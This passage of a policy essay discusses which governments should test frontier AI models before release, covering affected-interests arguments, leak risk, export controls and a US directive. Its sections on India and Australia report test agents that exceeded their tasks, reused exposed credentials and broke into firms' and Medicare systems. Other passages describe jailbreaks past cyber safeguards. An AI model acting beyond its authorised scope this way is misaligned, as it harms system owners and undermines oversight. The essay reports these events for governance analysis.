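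The United States and its allies were courting some of the same countries. El Salvador, which co-chaired the Dialogue, told the meeting that it had recently joined Pax Silica, which India had joined in February. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that India, Kenya and Brazil took part in discussions at the G7 summit that France hosted that summer. Developing countries invited by both sides could ask each for better terms, including access to unreleased models, but in Geneva they mostly asked for other things.

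### How far the demands reached unreleased models

France's delegate told the session on safety that countries must collectively take up the independent evaluation of AI models "before their rollout". This is a call for pre-deployment testing, but it leaves open who would do the testing, so France could support it and still prefer European evaluators.

Guterres came close to making the same demand on behalf of children. He proposed that companies pledge not to deploy any system children can access unless it has child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Many children can access general chatbots, so a strict reading would cover most leading models. However, the pledge would be voluntary, and he did not ask companies to admit testers from every region. For frontier systems in general, he wanted countries to agree on common baselines and common methods for evaluating risk.

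The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, suggested connecting different countries' regulatory sandboxes. Regulators could then run joint pilots, evaluate models and share the evidence before an AI application spread widely. A developing country could test systems in such a scheme, but only those that companies chose to submit. These would more often be lending or health applications than OpenAI's next unreleased model.

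Some governments wanted binding rules. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles were not enough and asked for rules that people could audit and enforce across borders. Luxembourg's prime minister was also willing to support binding international rules where voluntary ones fell short. Neither said such rules should give foreign officials the right to inspect a model.

The co-chairs' list of areas where views were converging is even less specific. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they found agreement on four points, none of which concerns testing: AI can help development, countries need support to overcome gaps in infrastructure and skills, governments must protect human rights and children, and nobody can govern AI alone. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! also found that the recurring theme was access to technology and the ability to set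 conditions on it.

The format partly explains this. The plenary's theme was how to spread the benefits of AI, and the United Nations' advance list of proposed topics for the Dialogue included access to AI applications, high-performance computing and open models. A minister with three minutes on that theme had little reason to discuss evaluation agreements with American companies. The Group of 77 also had to find wording acceptable to members as different as the Gulf states and countries where much of the population is offline. The speeches are good evidence of what these governments could agree to ask for together, but weaker evidence of what any one of them would accept if a developer offered it.

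The leaders of South Africa and Kenya were more direct in the joint statement they signed in September, asking for mandatory testing before deployment. The signatories can next raise that demand at the Dialogue's May 2027 meeting in New York.

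## The legitimacy case: affected interests and digital colonialism

Ministers with three minutes to speak in Geneva had little time to argue why their countries were entitled to a larger role in AI governance. One argument they could use is the affected-interests principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Another is that rich countries and their companies now dominate poorer ones through technology, which critics call digital colonialism. The principle is a good argument for giving excluded countries a voice in how evaluators test models, but a weaker one for giving them evaluator access. Most of the writing on digital colonialism concerns data, labour and markets, and little of it bears on testing.

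### Who should have a say

A vote cannot settle who belongs in the electorate, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote in it. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), the political philosopher Goodin argues against accepting whatever community history has produced, because that would leave no democratic objection to an electorate without women or workers. He would include everyone whose actions and choices affect one another. His version of the affected-interests principle, from *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), covers everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda".

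The words "any possible" prevent circularity. Suppose only people affected by the actual decision could take part in it. Kenyans would have a claim to a say if a developer released a model, because it would affect them, but not if the developer kept it off the market. Nobody could tell who was entitled to take part until the decision had been made. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) nevertheless defends the narrower reading, under which only those actually affected have a claim.

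The main rival principle gives a say only to people subject to a rule, meaning that they must obey it or that a state can coerce them. Kenyans do not have to obey Anthropic's decision to release a model, so on this view they cannot claim a say in it, however much it affects them. They are entitled to a say in Kenyan law, which could require developers to let Kenyan officials examine models on sale there, as European Union law does for its own officials. This gives excluded countries a remedy, but usually only once a model has reached their market.

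Some philosophers extend the rival principle to foreigners whom a state coerces, for example at its border. India might use that reasoning against the American directive of June 2026, which cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. But India's complaint would be about losing the use of a model, which would not give it a claim to test one.

The rival principle is too narrow for the dangers that frontier testers look for. If someone made a pathogen with a model's help, the pathogen's victims would have at least as strong a complaint as people who had to obey a bad law, even though nobody had ordered the victims to do anything.

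### The argument for evaluator access, step by step

Neither principle mentions AI models. To get from affected interests to evaluator access, an excluded government needs something like the following argument, in which steps 4 and 7 are conclusions and the rest are premises:

1. People whose interests a decision will probably affect should have a say in it.
2. A developer's decision to release a frontier model will probably affect people in countries such as India, Kenya and Brazil.
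3. Pre-deployment testing helps to settle that decision.
4. People in those countries should therefore have a say in pre-deployment testing.
5. Their governments can exercise that say for them.
6. A government has a real say in testing only if it has evaluator access.
7. The governments of India, Kenya and Brazil should therefore have evaluator access.

Premise 2, that releases affect people in these countries, is the easiest to defend. Adan points out in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that people can use a system to spread misinformation anywhere, whichever country released it. Its biases, safety faults and effects on jobs can also reach people in any country.

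Premise 3, that testing helps determine whether a model is released, is only partly true. The British institute cannot veto a release, so taking part in its testing would give a government little influence over the decision. Taking part in the European Commission's work could give it more, because the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

### The principle includes nearly everyone

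Goodin accepts that his principle leads to a worldwide electorate in which everyone votes on everything. He also grants that this may be politically impossible and, in the world as it is, perhaps even undesirable. The difficulty for model testing is that the principle does not single out the Global South. A dangerous release would also affect Canadians and Norwegians, and neither country's government is publicly known to test American models before release. If affected interests alone entitled a government to test models before release, nearly every government would qualify.

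Goodin argues that including too many people in a vote does no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would not affect the result. This reasoning does not apply to testing, because each extra tester takes up a developer's time and adds another place from which a model or its secrets could leak, whether or not the tester's country has much at stake.

A developer that could admit only a few more governments would need a way to rank their claims. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that gives people more voting weight the more a decision affects them relative to others. Under that rule, countries with poorly defended networks or few hospitals might rank above Norway. They also discuss a proposal by Goodin and a co-author to give everyone equal total voting power, which they could divide among decisions as they like. India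 could then use most of its share on cyber tests and leave other subjects to countries that cared more about them.

Ranking countries by exposure requires evidence that members of the UN's scientific panel said they lacked for the Global South. India could cite its dependence on digital payments and Kenya its dependence on mobile money, but nobody has produced a comparison that a developer could use to draw up a list.

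### An unreleased product and public decisions

A developer could reply to premise 1 that outsiders do not get to vote on a private company's choice about its own product. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman choosing among four suitors. Her choice deeply affects all four, but none of them is entitled to a share in making it. But *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* argues against Nozick's dismissal of the principle.

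The example of the suitors is a poor match for a frontier model in any case. Unlike the disappointed suitors, people whose hospital or bank is attacked with a model's help lose something they had a right to. Governments already inspect privately owned medicines and aircraft for this reason. The example does show that having an interest in a decision is not enough by itself to justify a say in it. An Indian software firm that would lose customers to a new model has an interest in its release, but that is no reason to let the firm examine the model first.

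The choice of who tests a model is also less private than the objection suggests. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to keep new models from the British institute, so one government was deciding which others could test them. Companies' property rights do not justify that request, and the people it affected included Britons with no vote in American elections.

One reply is that outsiders do have a complaint, but the remedy is to limit what the electorate may do to them rather than give them a vote. Americans could decide for themselves how to build and test models as long as they did not injure Indians, and Indians would need a vote only where injury was unavoidable. This is a serious alternative, because most people would rather avoid a cyberattack than have a vote on the model behind it. But somebody has to judge whether the developer has taken enough care, and at present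 that is mostly the developer itself.

### Whether governments speak for their people

Premise 5, that governments can exercise a say on their people's behalf, is doubtful in some countries and for some purposes. A ministry with access to an unreleased model might want to use it to learn how to break into a rival's network or the phones of journalists at home. Even a well-meaning government may be responsible for part of the harm, as with the digital identity schemes that worry Orembo.

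On Goodin's account, a guardian speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves, such as young children. A good guardian knows their interests and is willing to act on them even when the guardian's own interests differ. By that standard, the Kenyan government is better placed than a foreign one to know which languages and payment systems matter to Kenyans. Whether it is willing to act on that knowledge depends on the government of the day and the subject.

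The doubt applies more strongly to the present arrangement. When the British institute tests a model, it in effect acts as a guardian for people in Nairobi and São Paulo, who did not choose it and cannot remove the ministers who direct it. Fung and Gray describe people who feel profoundly affected by a decision but have no way to influence it because democracy is organised by territory. Kenyans are in this position with respect to Britain. They are also adults who can speak for themselves, so they don't fit the cases in which Goodin thinks guardians are appropriate.

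The objection is therefore a reason to choose a country's representatives carefully, but it hardly justifies excluding the country. Universities or civil society groups could do some of the testing, as Orembo proposes for a regional African institute.

### A say does not have to mean evaluator access

Premise 6, that a real say requires evaluator access, is the weakest part of the argument. A citizen can vote on whether to build a nuclear power station without inspecting the reactor. Similarly, Brazil could have a say in how evaluators test models without having access to unreleased ones. In an essay written before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Adan also asked for a place in discussions about AI governance, not for a right to examine models.

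Goodin allows substitutes for the vote. In discussing future generations, he writes that the principle requires "the vote, or equivalent protections". People who are not yet born cannot vote, so he wants the law to protect them instead. Indians can vote, so protection is a less natural substitute for them. *Global democracy* (Goodin 2010) points out that countries extended the vote late in their own democratisation. Earlier steps included limits on a ruler's arbitrary power and ways to hold the ruler to account. An excluded country could likewise start by asking developers to tell it about harm and explain their decisions, before asking to share in those decisions.

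The best argument for premise 6 is that having a say may be worth little to a government that cannot check what others tell it. If all the evidence comes from California and London, members without laboratories can only accept or doubt it. A government could reduce that dependence, though, by testing released models and getting fuller results from those who test unreleased ones. Evaluator access would help more, but it is not the only way to have a say.

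### The Indian intrusions

On 15 October 2026, India's cyber agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory rated "critical", *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, which reported harm from the testing itself. AI developers had told CERT-In several times that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

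The agents got in through ordinary weaknesses. Organisations had left passwords and connection settings exposed in application files and public code repositories, or had given cloud services too many permissions. Sometimes an agent found the same exposed credential again and reused it in a separate operation. CERT-In wrote that the agents had gone beyond what their tasks authorised.

None of the organisations noticed the intrusions. In every case, CERT-In learned of the intrusion from the developer, which had found it in an internal review. The agency's own threat-hunting uncovered a separate campaign, described in the same advisory, by criminals who used open-source AI tools to attack Indian targets for money. So India could detect some attacks by AI agents, but it depended entirely on the companies whose agents had caused the other intrusions to report them.

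The advisory omits most of what an outsider would need to judge how serious the intrusions were. The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) notes that CERT-In named no developer, model or victim and gave no numbers. CERT-In also did not disclose whether anyone had kept the data or whether the affected organisations knew of the breaches, though The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* reports that they did. Because the models are unnamed, it is also unclear whether any of them was unreleased at the time.

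CERT-In asked developers to keep test agents off the open internet except where a task required it, and to enforce this through network controls instead of instructions to the model. It also wanted an independent human operator to be able to stop an agent. According to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, the agency recommended that developers promptly notify it and any affected organisation when an agent interacts with a real system.

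Indian organisations must already report a cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it. That rule did not help here because the organisations had noticed nothing. The developers knew, but CERT-In described their disclosures as voluntary.

The intrusions weaken the objection that an unreleased model is a company's private business. That objection assumes that a model stays inside the company until release, and these agents did not. The intrusions also fit the narrow reading of the affected-interests principle, since the harm had already happened. But a decision about how to run an evaluation harmed the Indian organisations, whereas premise 2 concerns the decision to release a model. So the most direct remedy is a say in the safety rules for evaluations.

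### Australia's late notice

Australia has belonged to the Network since its launch and has its own safety institute. It also learned late that an American developer's agent had broken into one of its systems.

TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria when, on 19 June 2026, it failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

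Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. The company wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours.

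Australia caused part of the delay. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia spent some of that time confirming that the weakness was real. If the institute had known of it through the Network or its research agreement with Britain, it would not have had to wait for Services Australia.

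Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly about the wait of nearly three months. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice, but should have done so much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

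This is reasonable evidence that membership of the Network does not guarantee notice, which the Network's founding documents never promised. The comparison with India cannot show whether members hear sooner than non-members, because CERT-In gave no dates for the Indian intrusions. It also cannot show what evaluator access would have changed, since Australia is not publicly known to have any. NDTV lists American government sites among the systems that agents compromised in 2026, so testing agreements did not prevent such intrusions in the United States.

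### Why notice and testing need separate rules

If CERT-In had tested the models before release, it might have learned that they tended to exceed their instructions, as the British institute learned about Astra. It would not have learned that one of them had already read a particular Indian company's files, because that information was in the developers' records, which no foreign government could have searched with only a copy of the model. According to Information Age, OpenAI disclosed the week before the Australian hearing that it was searching some 50 petabytes of data for such incidents, using about 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

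Testing can give warning before anyone suffers harm, which notice of an intrusion cannot do. Fast notice still matters, because the victim can replace a stolen password and check what else the intruder did. CERT-In advises organisations to keep system activity logs for at least 180 days, according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026). If a developer took longer than that to report an intrusion, a victim that kept its logs for only the minimum period could no longer use them to check the developer's account.

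The case for a duty to notify also needs fewer premises. On almost any view, a company whose agent has entered somebody else's computer owes the owner an explanation, even if a product launch is not a public decision and India has no claim to share in it. The victim learns about its own system but gets no access to the model, so most of the security objections to evaluator access do not apply. A developer might reasonably withhold details of a weakness from others until the owner had repaired it, but it could still tell the owner at once.

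Australia is moving towards such a duty. On 10 November, its government published 18 recommendations from its investigation, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). OpenAI had told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. India could adopt a similar rule without joining the Network, though it would be harder to enforce against a company with few assets in India.

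### What critics of digital colonialism object to

Critics who use the language of colonialism have several complaints, and evaluator access would address few of them. The sociologists Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use "data colonialism" to describe how companies turn people's daily lives into data and take it for profit, as empires took land and resources. A government that tested a model before release might discover that it had memorised personal information, but the company would already have collected the data.

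Michael Kwet writes mainly about markets and infrastructure, particularly American companies' control of the software, hardware and networks that other countries depend on. Citing him, Okolo and Raji argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that Western corporations dominate markets in poorer countries, often at the expense of local firms. They use "technological colonialism" for a related dependence, in which countries have to adopt systems built for other societies and trained largely on Western data. Testing could show where such a system fails, but it could not supply a local alternative or the computing power to build one.

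Okolo and Raji's argument about rule-making is closer to testing. They argue that a few companies, among them Google, OpenAI and China's Baidu, set standards that everyone else has to follow, while the European Union's rules spread to countries that had no part in writing them. This supports excluded governments' demand for a say in the rules. It also makes the EU's AI Act an awkward template for those governments, although the Act gives the European Commission the kind of legal power to examine AI models that they lack. Kenya could copy that power and write its own list of harms to look for.

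*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, deals with testing most directly. It discusses the low-paid workers who label data for AI systems, and the practice of trying out unfinished systems on people in countries with weaker legal protection. Its example of this practice is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried its methods in Nigerian and Kenyan elections before using them in Britain and the United States. The paper criticises companies for testing on these populations, which is a separate issue from whether governments can test the companies' products. Better protection against experiments would address that criticism more directly than giving their governments a place in a British laboratory.

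The Indian intrusions fit part of this account. Agents under evaluation read Indian organisations' records without consent, and the evaluation mainly benefited the developers. But there is no evidence that any developer chose India because its laws were weaker. The agents used whatever credentials they found and also entered systems in Australia and the United States. The intrusions are good evidence that the testing was careless, but much weaker evidence that its harms follow a colonial pattern.

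"Colonialism" also suggests force, and most of the relationships these critics describe involve none. Indian officials spent months asking for Mythos. A defender of the term could answer that people may choose dependence when they have no good alternative, which fairly describes India's position after the June directive. If so, the aim should be to create alternatives, and evaluator access could even work against that aim. A government that tests on a developer's terms still relies on that developer, and its participation makes the arrangement look more legitimate.

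Okolo and Raji put more weight on what these countries do for themselves. In December 2024, Nigeria's House of Representatives gave a second reading to four combined AI bills, one of which provides for assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems. Okolo and Raji find that this bill lacks comprehensive legal requirements and technical specifications, so officials would still have to work out what a developer must show them and how to check it.

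## The security case for keeping the circle small

The main argument for letting only a few governments test models before deployment is the risk that a dangerous model will leak. That risk grows with every government a developer admits, including those with a good claim to take part. The argument is strong against sending model weights to many countries. It is weaker against letting governments query a model under supervision, and it hardly applies to sharing a summary of test results.

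### How testing could cause harm

Theft of the weights would do the most lasting damage, because a developer can close an account or repair a safeguard but cannot recall a stolen file. The thief could run the model on private machines, train away its refusals and pass on copies, and the developer could no longer see how it was used. Every site that holds a copy gives thieves another target, and a government with poor computer security adds to the risk even if it is honest.

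An attacker who could not get the weights might still break into a tester's account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) helps explain why such an account would be valuable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable went on general sale with classifiers that block most requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, because Anthropic considered it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. An outsider would need a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing safeguards, to get that ability from Fable, and by the end of June nobody had found one that worked across a wide range of attacks. An attacker who stole the password of an evaluator testing with the classifiers off could use that ability without a jailbreak.

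Even careful testers have accidents, as the British institute did when agents it was testing acted without permission on the live internet. A new laboratory with less experience would probably do no better.

Test findings can also help attackers. To fix a safeguard, a developer needs the exact prompts that got past it, and those prompts work for anybody until the fix is complete. Anthropic has proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak as more serious if it adds a lot to what the attacker could already do, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use or is easy to obtain. If a tester sent the prompts to fifty ministries, the jailbreak would become easier to obtain, and so more serious on this scale, even though the model hadn't changed.

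A government might also misuse a model on purpose. Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. The developer could monitor the government's testers, but a test of hacking ability consists of attacks, so hostile use would be hard to recognise. Officials could also record a flaw the model found in common software and exploit it months later without the model.

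### The American objections of April 2026

The White House raised some of these worries in late April, when Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos Preview. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, cite an unnamed official who said the administration had told the company it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the total would have risen from about 50 to about 120. Officials feared that wider access would lead to more misuse, and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone without slowing down the government's own work with the model.

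Some evidence supported the fear of misuse. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release, a few members of a private internet forum got into Mythos without permission. The details remain unclear, and neither account of the breach links it to a foreign government. The breach supports keeping the circle small, but it is not evidence that foreign members are the most likely to leak a model, since most of the organisations with access at the time were American.

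The worry about computing power was partly about who would get priority. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was already using Mythos. Two weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), the administration had itself been seeking wider access to the model. More data centres would remove this objection but would not address theft or misuse.

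Scarce computing power is also a better reason to limit defensive use than to limit testing. A bank that regularly scans its code needs the model indefinitely, while an evaluator needs it for a few weeks. Mythos Preview could use at most a billion tokens across all ten of the British institute's simulated network attacks. The developer's staff may be harder to spare than computing power. Anthropic promised in June to assign technical employees to work with American government evaluators during tests, and it could not do the same for fifty governments without taking many people off other work.

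India was asking for "equitable" access in the same week. Techlusive (2026) reported that request alongside the American concerns, but reported no American objection specific to India. The White House's resistance did not last, and the 2 June expansion brought in more than twice as many organisations as the April plan had included. Neither side has publicly explained what changed.

### How the risk adds up

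Suppose each government admitted has an independent 1% chance of a serious leak. The chance that none of *n* governments leaks is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% with 10 governments, 39% with 50, and 86% with all 193 members of the United Nations.

The 1% is an assumption for governments that hold a copy of the weights, since nobody has published a measured rate. If they could only query a model on the developer's servers, they would have no file to lose, and the developer could record every request, limit the number and close suspicious accounts. If they received only results, they would have no contact with the model. The tenfold drop in risk at each of these steps in the table is also an assumption.

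| Governments admitted | Copy of the weights (1% each) | Monitored remote queries (0.1% each) | Results only (0.01% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 193 | 86% | 18% | 2% |

On these assumptions, letting every government send monitored queries is less than twice as risky as giving the weights to ten governments. A leak from query access would usually do less damage. An intruder in a query account could do harm until the developer noticed, and leaked results might include a working jailbreak. The developer could respond in both cases, but it could do very little about stolen weights.

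Some governments are more likely to leak than others, so the choice of governments matters as well as the number. If 45 of 50 governments each have a 0.2% chance of a leak and the other five each have an 8% chance, the average is about 1% and the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Without those five, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 9%. Careful selection could therefore provide most of the security benefit of a very small circle, provided that somebody can identify the riskiest governments in advance.

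Leaks may not be independent either. If many ministries ran the same faulty software, one attacker could get into all of them at once. For a given risk per government, this clustering makes it less likely that any leak happens, but more likely that several happen together. The 39% would then be too high for the chance of at least one leak, which matters most because a single stolen copy of the weights does most of the harm. Repeated testing raises the risk, so ten governments that each test five models run the same total risk as fifty that each test one.

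The calculation is a better argument against admitting every country than against admitting any one country. If ten governments already hold the weights, adding an eleventh raises the chance of a leak from 9.6% to 10.5%. India could fairly argue that this increase is small enough to accept. But Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia could all argue the same, and a developer that agreed every time would end up with a large circle and a much higher risk of a leak.

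Companies with access to a model can leak it too. About 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). If each had a 0.1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak was 18%, and adding ten governments with the same access and the same risk would have raised it to 19%. Anyone who accepts 200 companies but rejects ten governments on security grounds must believe that governments are much worse at security than companies, or much more likely to misuse what they receive.

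### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government first tried to decide by country who could hold the weights of advanced American models. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly covered advanced chips, but its Federal Register abstract also lists a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a system in which exporters needed licences for most countries and buyers of the most advanced technology had to meet tiered security requirements.

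The rule favoured 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. India, Kenya, Brazil, Singapore and 17 of the European Union's 27 members were in a middle group with tighter limits. China and other countries under an American arms embargo faced the strictest treatment.

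The rule controlled weights, so on its face it did not prevent a foreign institute from querying a model on an American server. It covered the most dangerous kind of access, which no foreign government is publicly known to have had. It would have mattered more for India's later wish to run Mythos on its own premises.

The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it. In May 2025, after complaints from industry and American partners, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The rule remained formally in place until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule removed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

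The November rule requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert them. Exporters already needed such licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule exempts many sales to companies headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud provider in São Paulo may find it easier to get chips than a Brazilian public laboratory would. That could slow a government that wanted to test open-weight models on its own machines.

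### The directive of 12 June 2026

The government next restricted models through a private letter to one company. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompt that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration learned of the researchers' report no later than three days after Fable's release. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

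Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but as far as Just Security knew, it had never used one against every foreigner in the world.

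Anthropic thought the danger was minor. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could write the same demonstration. If so, the order denied foreigners something that a Chinese developer already offered them. But Anthropic's account should be treated with some caution, because the company was defending its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

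Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". This group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

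It is less clear when foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working with the government to readmit international partners, and a day later that it had restored access to both models. Indian officials were still negotiating for access to Mythos two weeks after that, so foreign partners probably did not all regain access at once.

The directive was a crude way to keep a model from dangerous recipients. British evaluators had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet the order's wording covered them as fully as it covered a hostile intelligence service. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order's defenders could say that it was an emergency stop,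 which officials narrowed after two weeks and lifted after less than three. That would justify a quick and clumsy first step, but it does not explain why the first organisations to get Mythos back were all American, when foreign members of the same programme had also passed Anthropic's security checks.

The dispute left the American government with more evaluator access than before. Anthropic promised the government computing power for testing and expanded pre-release access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It made no such promises to any other government, though it hoped the arrangement might be the beginnings of a "template" for coordination among countries.

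### What excluded states receive in return

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for limiting a dangerous technology to a few states. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members renounced them. In exchange, the treaty recognises the other members' right to civilian nuclear technology and promises cooperation in developing it. The five also undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to build them, which reassures those countries about one another.

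Nobody has made a comparable bargain over frontier AI. The excluded states have not promised to refrain from building such models or using them in attacks, and nobody has guaranteed them a supply. They can buy released models, download open-weight ones and read what the safety institutes publish, but the companies and institutes could stop providing any of these. The June directive interrupted the sale of Fable without notice, and India's later assurance against sudden cut-offs has no published text.

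AI inspections would also have to work differently from nuclear inspections, which mostly take place in states that have given up nuclear weapons. Kenyans who worry about a frontier model would want inspectors at the company that built it, in a country that has made no such commitment. The British institute's tests come closest to this, but they require the developer's consent, and for a few weeks in the autumn of 2026 they also required the White House's consent.

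The nuclear comparison makes a small circle look easier to maintain than it is. Enriching uranium takes large plants that are hard to hide, while a thief can copy model weights as a computer file and a rival company can train a model of similar ability. Chatham House argues that tighter restrictions will not fully prevent such capabilities from spreading. A small circle may still be worth keeping until a competitor or an open-weight developer catches up, since defenders can use the time to repair software, but a temporary lead is a weak reason to exclude countries permanently.

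American controls on encryption in the 1990s may be a closer precedent, as the Atlantic Council suggests in an analysis written for African governments. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition, and some companies sold foreigners deliberately weakened versions of their products. The United States relaxed the controls under pressure from open-source software, European governments and commercial demand. African countries eventually benefited but had little influence on the outcome. For AI, that history suggests a strong model at home and a weaker one abroad. Fable and Mythos already form such a pair, although Anthropic bases access on the user's purpose and trustworthiness, and some Americans can use only Fable.

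### Offensive use by states that already have access

Critics of the security case reply that at least one admitted state already uses these models to attack others. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive cyber operations, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. That use could include breaking into networks in China or Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says the rationale is that America's adversaries are expected to use such tools too. The Financial Times report relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations.

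If the report is right, willingness to use models only for defence does not distinguish the governments inside the circle from those outside it. Some of the computing power that the White House wanted to protect in April may have supported offensive operations, though no public evidence shows this.

The reply does not show that wider access is safe. If one government's attacks are dangerous, a second government's attacks add to the danger, and an American official could argue that the United States would be foolish to arm its rivals. That argument is coherent, but it concerns American advantage, and a government in Delhi or Nairobi has no reason to accept it as an argument about everyone's security. Such a government might even count the NSA among the dangers it wants an outside tester to examine.

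### Alliance and security practice

Choosing testers by alliance makes some sense. Allies often have officials with security clearances and agreements to protect each other's secrets, and they have more to lose by betraying a partner. This is evidence of good intentions, but it is much weaker evidence that a ministry's computers are secure.

Some of the 2026 failures happened in countries that the Diffusion Rule would have favoured. Britain's institute had the accident with agents on the live internet. An Australian agency left OpenAI's warning of a breach unread for almost 36 hours. Singapore, which helped lead the Network's first joint test, was not on the rule's list of 18 favoured countries.

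Instead of relying on alliance, a developer can examine the recipient's security, as Anthropic did with the partners it added to Project Glasswing in June, a few of them Indian. It could ask a Kenyan institute for the same evidence. But good security doesn't prove good intentions. A well-run intelligence service would pass the inspection easily and might be the recipient most able to misuse the model. Developers need to judge both security and intentions, and alliance is relevant only to intentions.

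Excluding competent foreign testers also harms security. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trusted cooperation that governments would need in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash caused with AI. The size of that loss depends on what those institutes would find, which a calculation of leak risk doesn't include.

### Countries that wait while others patch

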